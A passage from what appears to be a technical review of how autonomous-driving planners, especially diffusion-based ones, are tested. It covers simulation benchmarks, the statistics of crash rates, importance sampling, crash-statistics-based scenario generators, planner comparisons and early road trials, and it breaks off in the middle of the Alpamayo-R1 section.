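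The original NAVSIM has the planner produce only one plan per scene, so the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes it as an open-loop test with simulation-based metrics. It cannot show whether a planner that brakes too gently at first brakes harder as the pedestrian gets closer. The second version of NAVSIM adds a follow-up test called pseudo-simulation (*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). Before any planner takes the test, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues reconstruct each recorded street in three dimensions and render camera views from points around where the human driver was after four seconds. These points are 5 metres apart along the road and up to 2 metres to either side. The planner produces a plan for the original scene and for each rendered view, and the views closest to where its first plan would have taken the car count most. This tests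 recovery from small errors with about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop drive. But the test leaves out starting points that already involve a collision or a departure from the road, and pedestrians still replay their recorded movements.

NeuroNCAP, HUGSIM and AlpaSim render the reconstructed street from wherever the planner drives, so a camera-based planner can drive in closed loop. The reconstruction doesn't determine how other road users behave. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used AlpaSim scenes in which they replay their recorded movements. The simulator can also make the planner's own car move unrealistically. When a plan demanded more braking than the brakes could deliver, the simulator's controller steered to compensate, and the car spun. This happened in 32 of 433 scenes when Gao and colleagues passed their planner's raw output to the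 controller. An emergency stop could cause the same false failure.

Learned traffic models are meant to simulate road users who respond to the ego vehicle. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives pedestrians and drivers written roles, and a language model decides every two seconds what each of them does. Running these agents live is slow. The part of the benchmark that used them took 15.1 hours, against 1.5 hours for the part on collisions. For the collision part, the group generated three versions of each scenario in advance and replayed them for every planner, so the pedestrians again ignore the ego vehicle. They also moved at 2.0 metres per second on average, twice the speed of the pedestrians in the nuPlan recordings.

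*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) replaces AlpaSim's reconstructed images with video from a generator that NVIDIA trained on 21,000 hours of driving. The generator can produce extreme weather and unpredictable behaviour. These scenes may be closer to real emergencies than anything in the recordings, but there is less real footage to check them against.

### One run is one draw

A planner that starts from random noise can pass a scene on one run and crash on the next. In closed-loop simulation, it usually draws fresh noise each time it plans, so a 15-second nuPlan drive at ten plans a second involves 150 draws, and an early difference between runs can grow. Some simulators also add their own randomness.

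Suppose a planner has one chance in four of hitting a pedestrian in a given scene. It will pass a single run three times out of four, and the probability of at least one collision in four runs is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 percent. The tester then has to choose a scoring rule, which might count the scene as a quarter of a failure or as a full failure.

Two planners can compare differently depending on whether we measure the share of drives that crash or the share of scenes with at least one crash. Suppose both planners are run many times on the same 1,000 scenes. The first always crashes in 40 scenes and never in the rest. The second has a one-in-four chance of crashing in each of 160 scenes and never crashes elsewhere. Both crash in 4 percent of drives on average, but the first crashes at least once in 4 percent of scenes and the second in nearly 16 percent.

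| Runs per scene | Consistent planner | Erratic planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 15.1% |

A crash rate should be averaged over all runs of a scene, because a car on the road meets each event only once. Marking a scene as failed if any run crashes is a good way to find faults, but the number of failed scenes grows with the number of runs, so the results are comparable only between planners given the same number of runs per scene.

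Repeated runs also make the average more precise, up to a point. With N scenes and R runs of each,

variance of the measured rate = (B + W / R) / N

where B is the variance of the crash probability between scenes and W is the average of p · (1 − p) within them. For the erratic planner, B is 0.0084 and W is 0.03, so four runs per scene cut the variance by 59 percent. Four times as many scenes would have cut it by 75 percent for the same computing time. For the consistent planner, W is zero and repeated runs add nothing. New scenes are therefore the better purchase when they are available, and repeats are worthwhile for hand-built hazards, of which there are few.

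Most tests still use one run per scene. Gao and colleagues ran each of their 433 scenes once, but trained their planner three times with different random seeds. They treat a score difference as real only if it exceeds 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.034 when there is only one trained version. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) gives each finalist one or two extra evaluation runs, depending on the track, to reduce variance. In October 2026, its organisers re-scored every existing entry after correcting an error that had wrongly recorded cars as leaving their route. Repeated runs do not reveal such an error, because it recurs in all of them.

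### How many scenes it takes

Suppose one planner collides in 4 percent of scenes and another in 3 percent. A test with 80 percent power detects a real difference four times in five, at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of independent scenes it needs for each planner is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which comes to 7.85 · 0.0675 / 0.0001, or about 5,300. On 433 scenes these two planners would have roughly 17 and 13 collisions, a gap that chance easily produces.

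Running both planners on the same scenes can reduce the number of scenes needed to compare them, because scenes that both pass or both fail no longer add noise. The reduction depends on how many of their crashes happen in the same scenes.

| Overlap of the crashes | Only the first crashes | Only the second crashes | Scenes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second crashes only where the first does | 1% | 0% | about 780 |
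| They share two thirds of the second's crashes | 2% | 1% | about 2,350 |
| They overlap only by chance | 3.9% | 2.9% | about 5,300 |

Randomness in a planner reduces the overlap, since one planner may fail a scene and the other pass it by chance alone. Pairing therefore helps less when planners are more random, unless each scene is run several times.

Comparing planners on severe failures takes far more scenes. If one collision in ten is severe, the rates to compare are 0.4 and 0.3 percent, and telling them apart takes about 55,000 scenes per planner without pairing. Scenes from the same stretch of driving also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent scenes.

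A test with no crashes is weak evidence of safety. If a planner has no crashes in N independent scenes, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its crash rate is below about 3/N, which is 0.7 percent for 433 scenes. Road testing alone is impractical for the same reason. If human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a car would have to drive some 300 million miles without one to show that it is no worse, and this would have to be shown again after every major software change.

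### From scenario failures to crashes per mile

The rate that matters on the road is a sum over types of scenario:

severe crashes per mile = sum of (occurrences per mile × chance of a collision × chance that the collision is severe)

The first factor is the exposure. The following numbers are invented, but they show how the terms combine.

| Scenario | Occurrences per million miles | Chance of a collision | Chance that it is severe | Collisions per million miles | Severe crashes per million miles |
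|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 20 | 20% | 15% | 4 | 0.600 |
| Car cuts in closely | 1,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 5 | 0.100 |
| Slow queue ahead | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 5 | 0.025 |
| Total | | | | 14 | 0.725 |

An update that halves collisions with cars removes 36 percent of all collisions but only 9 percent of severe ones, while one that halves collisions with pedestrians removes 14 percent of all collisions and 41 percent of severe ones. A planner with fewer simulated collisions than another can therefore be more dangerous.

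Planner papers usually report only the middle factor, the chance of a collision in a chosen set of scenes. They average over scenes as if each were equally common, or as common as it happens to be in the chosen set. The 20 percent in the first row therefore depends on how many of the tested pedestrians appear one second ahead of the car and how many appear two seconds ahead. The collisions per kilometre that Wintel and colleagues reported for CARLA can't be read as a road rate either, because benchmark designers can put far more conflicts into a kilometre than an ordinary street contains.

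Crash databases record how often human drivers have a given type of crash. That rate is the exposure, meaning how often drivers meet the hazard, multiplied by their chance of failing to avoid the crash. To work out the exposure from these databases, researchers would also need to count near misses and the times someone stepped into the road and the driver handled it without trouble.

The severity factor is missing because most simulators record only whether contact occurred. NeuroNCAP is an exception because its score depends partly on impact speed. Even with all the factors, the sum is too low because it leaves out scenarios nobody thought to test.

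### Estimating very small failure rates

Ordinary random simulation, often called Monte Carlo simulation, estimates a failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the number of runs. The estimate's relative error is about 1 / √(number of failures), so 100 failures give the rate to within roughly 10 percent. If one run in a million fails, seeing 100 failures takes about 100 million runs.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* is unusual in having such a reference. It describes a simulated intersection where one other vehicle approaches and the ego vehicle's sensor makes random errors. When the other vehicle came from the south, the same road as the ego vehicle, the researchers needed 707 million runs to collect 1,028 collisions.

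They then trained a diffusion model to generate sensor errors that cause collisions, without any accident data. The first batch is ordinary random errors. The simulator runs each one, and the model trains on the 10% that brought the vehicles closest together. It then generates a new batch, and the cycle repeats with a stricter cutoff each time. Training took between 16 and 90 hours per direction on one older graphics card.

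| Direction of the other vehicle | Ordinary runs | Collision rate in ordinary runs | Collisions among generated runs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707.2 million | 1.45 per million | 21.3% | 0.80 |
| West | 50 million | 21.7 per million | 0.94% | 0.43 |
| East | 11 million | 92.5 per million | 1.60% | 0.78 |
| North | 2.5 million | 757 per million | 0.48% | 0.90 |

The model produces a collision from the south once in every five attempts, compared with once in every 690,000 for random simulation. For collisions from the north, it is only about six times as efficient as random simulation. The cross-entropy method, an older technique, found no collisions from the south. It fits a bell curve to the errors that come closest to a crash.

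The coverage of 0.43 for the west means that the model missed much of the range of brute-force collisions, even though the comparison included over 1,000 generated collisions. Finding this gap required the 50 million ordinary runs.

The 21.3 percent describes the generator and not the car, whose collision rate remains 1.45 in a million. To get from generated failures back to a rate, a tester can use importance sampling. It draws the errors x from a distribution q that makes failures common, and corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

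estimated rate = average of [1 if x causes a collision, otherwise 0] · p(x) / q(x)

where p is the probability density of the error in normal operation. Suppose a collision happens whenever one sensor error exceeds 4.5 standard deviations, which has a probability of 3.4 in a million. If the tester shifts the bell curve so that its centre lies at 4.5, half the draws cause a collision. A thousand of them then give the rate to within about 7 percent, for which ordinary simulation would need some 58 million runs.

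When q misses a kind of failure, the method underestimates the collision rate without any warning. If errors below −4.5 also cause collisions, the true rate is 6.8 in a million, but samples from the shifted curve almost never include such errors. The estimate stays at 3.4 in a million, with the same margin of error. A generator with a coverage of 0.43 could cause the same mistake on a larger scale.

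Using a diffusion model as q also means extra computation for the weights, because an ordinary sampler gives the probability of each denoising step but not of the finished sample. The validation study mentions importance sampling only as earlier work and gives no failure rate based on its generated samples. Its brute-force rates depend on an assumed level of sensor noise, which the researchers chose to produce a workable number of collisions instead of measuring it on a real car.

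### Tests built from crash statistics

The failures a generator finds depend on the situations it is designed to create. *CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses US crash data to choose attacks that resemble the way accidents begin, but does not reconstruct individual accidents. An NHTSA typology describes the situations that precede crashes, and two federal databases provide how common each type is and what the participants were doing. Jing and colleagues use these sources to derive manoeuvres such as a lead vehicle braking, a cut-in or a crossing at a junction, each with conditions on the road layout. A cut-in, for example, needs an adjacent lane.

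For each recorded scene, the method lists the possible pairs of vehicle and manoeuvre, runs seven checks on each pair and picks the best supported one. A flow-matching traffic model then drives the chosen vehicle, the attacker. Every half second, guidance bends the attacker's trajectory towards the ego vehicle's latest plan, within limits on speed, braking and jerk, while the type and timing of the manoeuvre stay fixed. If the ego vehicle yields, the attacker adjusts its path but still cuts in.

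Jing and colleagues tested five planners on 100 nuPlan and 100 nuScenes scenes. On nuPlan, their attacker collided with the two learned planners in 34.5 percent of drives, the same rate as SAFE-SIM, an earlier generator. But it hit a third vehicle in 10.5 percent of drives, compared with 20 percent for SAFE-SIM, so the collisions came from more orderly traffic. The test used one random seed.

Cars driven by the three rule-based planners touched another vehicle in 59 percent of the nuPlan drives but touched the chosen attacker in only 9.7 percent. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths, and the count includes contacts regardless of fault. Many of the contacts with these vehicles may therefore have happened because a replayed car drove into the ego vehicle, which was no longer where the human driver had been.

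The contact rate also depends heavily on how the attack is built. On a separate set of 100 scenes, each run with three seeds, the full method caused contact with Diffusion Planner in 23 percent of drives. Picking the attacking vehicle at random lowered the rate to 7.7 percent for the same planner and scenes. Some contacts may be unavoidable, because none of the seven checks tests whether the ego vehicle could have escaped. CrashDojo can expose weaknesses and compare planners under the same attack method, but it cannot estimate a real-world crash rate. It uses accident statistics only to help select attacks and does not weight the results by how often each situation occurs on the road.

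### Do simulators agree with each other?

Agreement between two simulators is easier to measure than agreement between a simulator and real driving. Cao and colleagues tested 83 planners in both pseudo-simulation and nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. Pseudo-simulation scores explained 80 percent of the variation in the closed-loop scores (R² = 0.8), compared with 70 percent for the best single-stage scoring. Distance from the human trajectory was almost unrelated to the closed-loop scores.

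The 83 planners belong to only five families, none of which uses diffusion, and they range from planners that hold a constant speed to strong rule-based ones. A score that sorts such a mixed group correctly may still rank two good planners in the wrong order if they differ by only a few points. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found that NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores tend to rise together, but some planners swap places because the two benchmarks reward caution and progress differently.

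Gao and colleagues report a more worrying rank correlation of −0.6 between NAVSIM and AlpaSim scores among the six models for which they give both. AutoVLA scored 89.5 out of 100 on NAVSIM and 0.185 out of 1 on AlpaSim, whereas Gao and colleagues' own planner scored 88.5 and 0.907. Six models is a small sample, and only the two that did best on AlpaSim had trained in it. When the models without closed-loop training failed, the car left the road or its route in more than half of the scenes, and most failures were not collisions with something ahead.

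A collision score can reward a model for stalling. In HUGSIM's comparison, openpilot, a driver-assistance model, had the best collision-free subscore, 0.819, but it often stalled and completed only 22 percent of its routes.

Reconstructed images seem to be a smaller problem than these differences. Cao and colleagues tested a planner trained only on real images on real and rendered versions of the same scenes. With rendered images, its score for labeling the road and vehicles around it fell from 46.0 to 37.6 out of 100, but its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. The planning score fell to 44.2 when the rendered views started from shifted positions, which Cao and colleagues attribute mainly to the planner's poor recovery rather than to the images.

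### Do simulators agree with the road?

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and only 61 measured more than one of the four things that could differ: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Failures found in simulation may carry over only partly to a physical vehicle. Cao and colleagues say they do not claim any correlation between pseudo-simulation and real driving.

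The best measured agreement between simulated and real driving comes from *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by NVIDIA. It compared real drives through 138 intersections and 75 curves with simulated versions of the same events, using the same driving software in both. NVIDIA identifies the simulator as AlpaSim. The correlation between simulated and real values was above 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the distance from the lane centre, and it reached 0.995 for the closest distance at intersections.

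Sim2Val uses this agreement to make real data go further. Suppose that the 138 real intersections happened to be easier than usual. Simulating them alongside 781 others shows how much easier they were, and the researchers correct the real average accordingly. With n real drives, k additional simulated ones and a correlation of ρ,

variance = (1/n) · (1 − ρ² · k / (k + n)) · variance of a single real drive

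The correction cut the variance by 82.9 percent for the closest distance at intersections. Matching that precision with real driving alone would have taken 807 intersections. The correction cut the variance by 70 to 82 percent for the other three combinations of place and measure.

Simulated and real results do not always correlate strongly. When Luo and colleagues applied the same method to a four-legged robot, the simulated and real errors in its walking speed correlated at only 0.07, and simulation saved almost no real-world testing. On the road, part of the agreement may arise because the simulator reconstructs each scene from the same drive it is compared with. If the simulated car follows nearly the same path past the same vehicles, its closest distance to them will match the real one.

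Neither measure is a crash, and Luo and colleagues point out that their method concerns averages and may miss safety-critical extremes. If simulated and real collisions correlated at 0.5, the formula would give a saving of 21 percent with the same numbers of drives. Estimating that correlation would require a fair number of real collisions, and 138 passages through intersections will normally contain none.

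## Do diffusion planners crash less than other planners in simulation?

One planner may beat another because of how it generates trajectories, or because it has a better scorer, more training data or hand-written rules. In most published comparisons, the planners differ in several of these ways at once. Many comparisons also report only a total score that combines collisions with other measures.

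### Diffusion Planner against hand-written rules

nuPlan's usual test set, Val14, contains mostly ordinary driving, and Test14-hard contains harder scenes. The table gives the closed-loop scores that Zheng and colleagues report for both, with reactive and with replayed traffic. PlanTF is a transformer network that learns by imitation and does not use diffusion.

| Planner | Val14, reactive | Test14-hard, reactive | Val14, replayed | Test14-hard, replayed |
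|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 77.3 | 62.3 | 75.6 | 56.2 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.1 | 75.2 | 92.8 | 65.1 |
| PlanTF | 77.0 | 61.6 | 84.3 | 69.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | 82.8 | 69.2 | 89.9 | 76.0 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | 92.9 | 82.0 | 94.3 | 78.9 |
| Human driver's recorded path | 80.3 | 68.8 | 93.5 | 86.0 |

Without its rule-based refinement module, Diffusion Planner beats PlanTF in every test but scores 9.3 points below the rule-based PDM-Closed on Val14 with reactive traffic. Adding the module raises its score by 10.1 points, putting it 0.8 points ahead of PDM-Closed. Rules alone can therefore achieve nearly all of the final score on ordinary scenes.

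On the hard scenes, the refined planner scores 6.8 points higher than PDM-Closed, so the rules seem to work better when they have a learned trajectory to refine. Part of that lead exists because the test set was built from scenes in which PDM-Closed had done badly.

A planner with refinement can score well without a particularly good trajectory generator. The refinement module comes from STR2, an earlier planner with 800 million parameters. Without refinement, STR2 scored only 65 on Val14 with replayed traffic. *SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists the refined STR2 at 93 with reactive traffic, the same as the refined Diffusion Planner. PLUTO, which adds rules to a non-diffusion network, scored 80.1 on the hard scenes with replayed traffic, against 78.9 for the refined Diffusion Planner.

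PDM-Closed gains ten points on the hard scenes when traffic reacts, while Diffusion Planner loses seven. PDM-Closed probably benefits in reactive mode because it builds its plans with IDM, the same rule the simulated traffic follows. The human driver's path loses 13 points on Val14 in this mode because it suited the traffic that was really there, so a planner that scores above it isn't necessarily driving better than a human.

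#### How many of the missing points are collisions?

Zheng and colleagues give no collision figures for nuPlan, but the scores they report limit how often each planner can have crashed. A collision with a road user makes the score of a scene zero, so PDM-Closed, which averages 92.1, can have had one in at most 7.9 percent of scenes. For Diffusion Planner, which averages 82.8, the limit is 17.2 percent. Ku and Lyu counted crashes in about 7 percent of a nuPlan test set on which Diffusion Planner scored 0.83, so collisions probably explain fewer than half of the points it lost. PDM-Closed could have crashed as often as that and still scored 92.1, so the nine-point gap doesn't show which of the two crashes more.

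### A different vehicle

Zheng and colleagues also collected 200 hours of driving by a delivery vehicle from the Chinese company Haomo.AI, and tested planners on this data in simulation. The vehicle is about a metre wide, drives slowly, uses bike lanes and often meets pedestrians and cyclists. They retrained the learned planners on the new data and gave the rule-based ones the vehicle's dimensions. They do report collisions for these tests.

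| Planner | Score | Collision subscore | Time-to-collision subscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 75.4 | 86.0 | 79.4 |
| PDM-Closed | 81.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| PLUTO with its rules | 83.5 | 89.0 | 85.6 |
| PLUTO without its rules | 87.8 | 92.7 | 87.6 |
| PlanTF | 90.9 | 95.0 | 90.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | 92.1 | 96.0 | 91.0 |

Diffusion Planner lost 4 points for at-fault collisions, while the rule-based PDM-Closed lost 13.5. The percentages look like fractions of roughly 200 scenes, which would mean about 8 collisions against 27, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But PlanTF, which doesn't use diffusion, lost only 5 points, or about two more scenes than Diffusion Planner. Nearly all of Diffusion Planner's advantage over PDM-Closed therefore comes from learning from this vehicle's own data, which PlanTF also did.

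PLUTO's rules raise its score on nuPlan's replayed traffic, but they made it collide more often in this test. Zheng and colleagues explain that PDM-Closed and PLUTO contain features made for nuPlan. Rules can prevent collisions in the traffic they were designed for and cause them elsewhere. This test did not include the refined Diffusion Planner, which also relies on rules.

### Hazards that a careful driver could avoid

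A generated hazard can be an unfair test if no planner could have escaped it. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Huawei and the Technical University of Munich, address this by setting the attack first and then working out an escape.

Each test starts from a scene in which nothing dangerous happens and changes the movements of one other road user, the attacker. The attacker might brake in front of the ego vehicle, cut in, turn across its path or walk into the road. The attack has to threaten the ego vehicle if it carries on as before. A separate program then checks that the ego vehicle can still escape if it reacts 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes visible. In the main set of cut-in and braking scenes, braking in the lane was always enough and never required a deceleration of more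 than 2.0 metres per second squared, much less than an emergency stop.

Zeng and colleagues ran Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, which uses flow matching, in closed loop on 100 such scenes from each of two collections, nuScenes and CommonRoad. Each planner drove every scene four times. For comparison, a reactive planner without learning drove the CommonRoad scenes once, because it is deterministic. A run counted as a failure if the ego vehicle had an at-fault collision or left the road.

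| Scenes | Planner | Failures with the hazard | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 6% (2–10) | 0% (0–1) |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 17% (11–24) | 2% (0–5) |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 13% (8–20) | 3% (0–7) |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 18% (8–28) | 4% (1–8) |
| CommonRoad | Reactive reference | 8% (3–14) | 1% (0–4) |

Brackets show 95 percent intervals. Almost all of the extra failures were at-fault collisions with the attacker. Diffusion Planner failed more often than the reference, but their intervals overlap widely. With one run per scene, distinguishing a rate of 13 percent from one of 8 percent would take about 590 scenes per planner. The reference also ran in a different simulator, which could have raised or lowered its rate.

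The choice of scenes favours Diffusion Planner. On CommonRoad, Zeng and colleagues started each scene from Diffusion Planner's own plan and dropped the scene if that plan already collided or left the road, which removed 37 percent of the full set. When they started from another planner's plans instead, the hazards raised the failure rates of the two learned planners by 7 and 18 percentage points. On this evidence, Diffusion Planner has no advantage over a simple reactive planner in avoidable emergencies and may be somewhat worse.

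#### Harder braking

Zeng and colleagues then made the same hazards more severe. In the harder version, the attacker brakes to a standstill. Even if the ego vehicle brakes as soon as it can respond, it must decelerate at more than 4 metres per second squared to stop behind the attacker with a small margin. Avoiding contact within the five-second scene takes less braking, about 2 metres per second squared in the median braking scene from nuScenes.

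| Hazard | Scenes | Diffusion Planner, default | Diffusion Planner, harder | Flow Planner, default | Flow Planner, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes, nuScenes | 64 | 8% | 11% | 13% | 42% |
| Vehicle ahead brakes, CommonRoad | 82 | 9% | 28% | 14% | 57% |
| Vehicle cuts in, then stops, nuScenes | 62 | 2% | 15% | 9% | 58% |

Zeng and colleagues give no result for the reactive planner on the harder scenes, so the table compares each learned planner only with itself and with the other one. Flow Planner fails two to four times as often as Diffusion Planner, although the two methods are closely related. That gap is larger than any gap in this test between a generative planner and the reference. The type of generative method is therefore a poor guide to how a planner handles a car that stops in front of it.

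#### Pedestrians and cyclists

Only 11 of the nuScenes scenes had a pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road. Diffusion Planner failed in about nine more of its 44 runs with the hazard than without it, an increase of 20 percentage points. The interval runs from −2 to +57 points, so the hazard may have had no effect or may have caused failures in more than half of the runs.

#### Following distance

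The study also retrained Diffusion Planner with generated hazards making up one in nine training samples. The test set was 616 dangerous scenes, selected because the original or a comparison planner had failed or come close to failing. On these scenes, retraining reduced the failure rate from 36.8 to 34.0 percent. The rate fell to 26.7 percent when the target trajectories also kept a gap of 1.5 seconds to the vehicle ahead. Training on hazards from a rival generator, whose targets aimed for the same gap, reduced it to 21.7 percent.

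Zeng and colleagues conclude that the gap in the target trajectories, not the choice of hazard generator, determined the size of the gain. The safer planners also covered 3 to 5 percent less distance in the harmless versions of the scenes. Two planners can therefore have different crash rates because one follows more closely, whether or not either uses diffusion.

### Jaywalkers, roadworks and parked cars

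Fan and colleagues compared planners on all eight categories of unusual events in interPlan, of which the table shows four.

| Planner | All categories | Pedestrian steps out | Roadworks | Accident ahead | Overtaking a stopped car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 31 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 48 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| PlanTF | 33 | 33 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| PLUTO | 48 | 56 | 54 | 9 | 17 |
| Diffusion Planner | 24 | 7 | 17 | 0 | 15 |
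| Diffusion-ES | 57 | 13 | 71 | 51 | 52 |
| SAH-Drive | 64 | 47 | 72 | 44 | 78 |

The two planners that rely most on diffusion score lowest of the seven when a pedestrian steps out. Diffusion-ES, which searches among samples for one with a high reward, is among the best at getting past obstacles, but Fan and colleagues attribute its pedestrian score of 13 to collisions with people who appear suddenly. IDM stays in its lane and stops, which is right for a pedestrian, so its pedestrian score of 66 reflects caution more than skill. It scores zero where the car has to go around something.

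The pedestrian scores are very uncertain. Diffusion Planner scored 7 points here, but 26 when Reddy and colleagues tested it on ten scenarios in this category. With so few scenarios, different outcomes in two of them are enough to explain the gap. IDM scored far higher than Diffusion Planner in both tests.

#### Switching between rules and diffusion

SAH-Drive combines PDM-Closed with a small diffusion model trained only on a reduced version of nuPlan. Both planners propose trajectories, a simulated controller drives them, and the same rule-based formula scores the results. If only one planner scores poorly, the car follows the other. If both score poorly, it follows the diffusion model, which may find a way through. Otherwise, it chooses between them using a running record of past scores. The number of diffusion samples halves when the best one scores well and doubles when it doesn't.

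The diffusion side does not drive its best sample directly. It blends it with the best rule-based proposal:

blend = (w₁ · rule proposal + w₂ · diffusion proposal) / (w₁ + w₂)

where each weight is e^(α · (own score − higher of the two scores)), and α sets how strongly the better one dominates. This guards against reckless samples, but it can bring back the averaging problem when one proposal stops for a pedestrian and the other steers around them.

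SAH-Drive scored 62 overall using only diffusion, 40 using only rules, and 64 using both. Almost all of the gain from diffusion came in scenarios with obstacles. Without diffusion, the score fell from 78 to 9 in overtaking scenarios and from 44 to 0 in accident scenarios.

For pedestrians, the full system scored 47, one point below PDM-Closed in the main comparison. SAH-Drive's rules-only version scored 29, although it should behave much like PDM-Closed. The 19-point gap between those two again amounts to about two scenes in ten. Fan and colleagues describe the drop from the full system to rules alone as a 38 percent loss, but the evidence is too weak to say that diffusion helped with pedestrians.

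SAH-Drive needs up to a second per plan when it uses diffusion, compared with about 0.1 seconds for PDM-Closed. A one-second delay is too long when a pedestrian steps out one second ahead of the car.

### Strong planners without diffusion

DrivoR, described by Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, plans from camera images and produces several distinct trajectories without any random noise. It starts from a fixed set of learned codes, and a network turns each code into one trajectory for the current scene. Training corrects only the trajectory closest to the human driver's:

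loss = smallest ‖candidate − human trajectory‖₁ over all candidates

In the pedestrian example, one code can learn to brake and another to steer, because the scenes where drivers braked don't change the steering code during training. A second network then estimates how each candidate trajectory would do on every part of the NAVSIM score, and the car follows the one with the best estimated result.

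| Planner | NAVSIM score | Collision subscore | Time-to-collision subscore | Progress subscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that sees only the car's own motion and route command | 65.6 | 93.0 | 83.6 | 62.8 |
| PDM-Closed | 89.1 | 94.6 | 89.9 | 99.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 | 98.2 | 94.7 | 82.2 |
| ReCogDrive | 90.8 | 97.9 | 94.9 | 87.3 |
| DrivoR | 93.1 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 89.1 |
| DrivoR with added simulated data | 94.6 | 99.1 | 96.9 | 91.6 |
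| Human driver | 94.8 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |

PDM-Closed scores a point higher than DiffusionDrive because it drives further, even though it loses three times as many points for collisions. DrivoR does better than both diffusion planners in every column. It loses 1.1 points for at-fault collisions, compared with 1.8 for DiffusionDrive, and fewer when trained on more data. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) has since reported a planner that scores 95.6, higher than the human driver.

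DrivoR also has a different image network, and its scorer learned to predict the benchmark's subscores, whereas DiffusionDrive's learned to recognise what a human would do. The comparison therefore shows that a planner can do without diffusion, but not that diffusion made DiffusionDrive worse.

Near-perfect collision subscores on NAVSIM do not carry over to longer drives. HUGSIM is a closed-loop test with 345 scenes, and its main score multiplies the share of the route completed by an average of moment-to-moment safety and comfort. Kirby and colleagues report that DrivoR scored 35.7 out of 100 and completed half of the route on average. A camera-only version of Transfuser scored 23.7.

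#### Learning without human drivers

Other planners learn by self-play, which is reinforcement learning in simulated traffic made up of copies of the planner. The best-known example is Gigaflow, described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025). Its simulator produces 42 years of driving per hour on one eight-GPU computer, and the planner trains without human driving data. It beat the previous best results on CARLA, nuPlan and a Waymo benchmark, and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents.

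Gigaflow's planner drove more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). The planner met only copies of itself in traffic, so this figure is not comparable with Diffusion Planner's results among replayed or rule-based vehicles. The 2026 study tried to reproduce Gigaflow with the PufferDrive simulator, but its planners did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

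*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies the idea to DrivoR. A planner that receives exact positions first learns by self-play, then teaches DrivoR to drive from rendered images. The study reports a relative gain of 60 percent from this closed-loop training. Vehicles in the training simulator respond to one another, so self-play can create new conflicts between them, but pedestrians and cyclists only repeat their recorded movements.

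### Changing only the part that generates trajectories

To isolate the effect of diffusion, researchers have to replace only the planner's decoder, the part that produces its output. Four comparisons already described come close to this: those by Holtz and colleagues, Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues, and Liao and colleagues, and the one in *MeanFuser*. Generative decoders scored 0.6 to 4.5 points higher on the various benchmarks, but even the largest gain was no bigger than the spread in the results. Only Holtz and colleagues also measured something close to crashes. They found that the rate of failures from wrong acceleration or braking fell by about a fifth.

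Zheng and colleagues credit diffusion for Diffusion Planner's lead over PlanTF, but their experiments don't establish whether diffusion is the cause. On the Test14 set with replayed traffic, the lead is 3.6 points. Rescaling the training data to centre its values on zero added 4.2 points, and giving the decoder each vehicle's current position added 8.1. Either change could account for the whole lead, and Zheng and colleagues never replaced diffusion with a single-answer decoder. Pal and colleagues' alternative decoder doesn't provide that comparison because it also uses diffusion.

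A shared contest may at least test the planners on the same scenes. The AlpaSim challenge, which NVIDIA runs with two partners, tests every entry on private scenes, including recordings from nine countries, and publishes a safety metric separately from the driving score. It compares complete systems, so it can show which planner crashes least in that simulator, but measuring the effect of the decoder would require a separate experiment.

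## What has been shown on real roads?

Diffusion planners have driven real vehicles in several published trials. The trials show that a diffusion planner can run fast enough for a car and handle some ordinary traffic, but the trials cover too little distance to show how often one would seriously hurt someone. Commercial driverless fleets have driven far enough to measure this, but their crash records reflect the whole service, and the planner is only one part of it.

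### Alpamayo-R1 from training to the car

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model's training data and its tests in simulation and on city streets. The model, from the same family as Alpamayo 1, 1.5 and 2, receives the car's recent motion and images from two forward-facing cameras. As in Alpamayo 1, a language model first writes a short explanation, and a separate flow-matching network then generates the trajectory in five or ten steps. This network has access to the language model's internal state, including the explanation.

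The plan consists of 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration a and a curvature κ for each tenth of a second. A fixed formula converts them into motion. If v is the speed, θ the heading and Δt a tenth of a second, the next speed and heading are

v′ = v + a · Δt

θ′ = θ + κ · v · Δt + ½ · κ · a · Δt²

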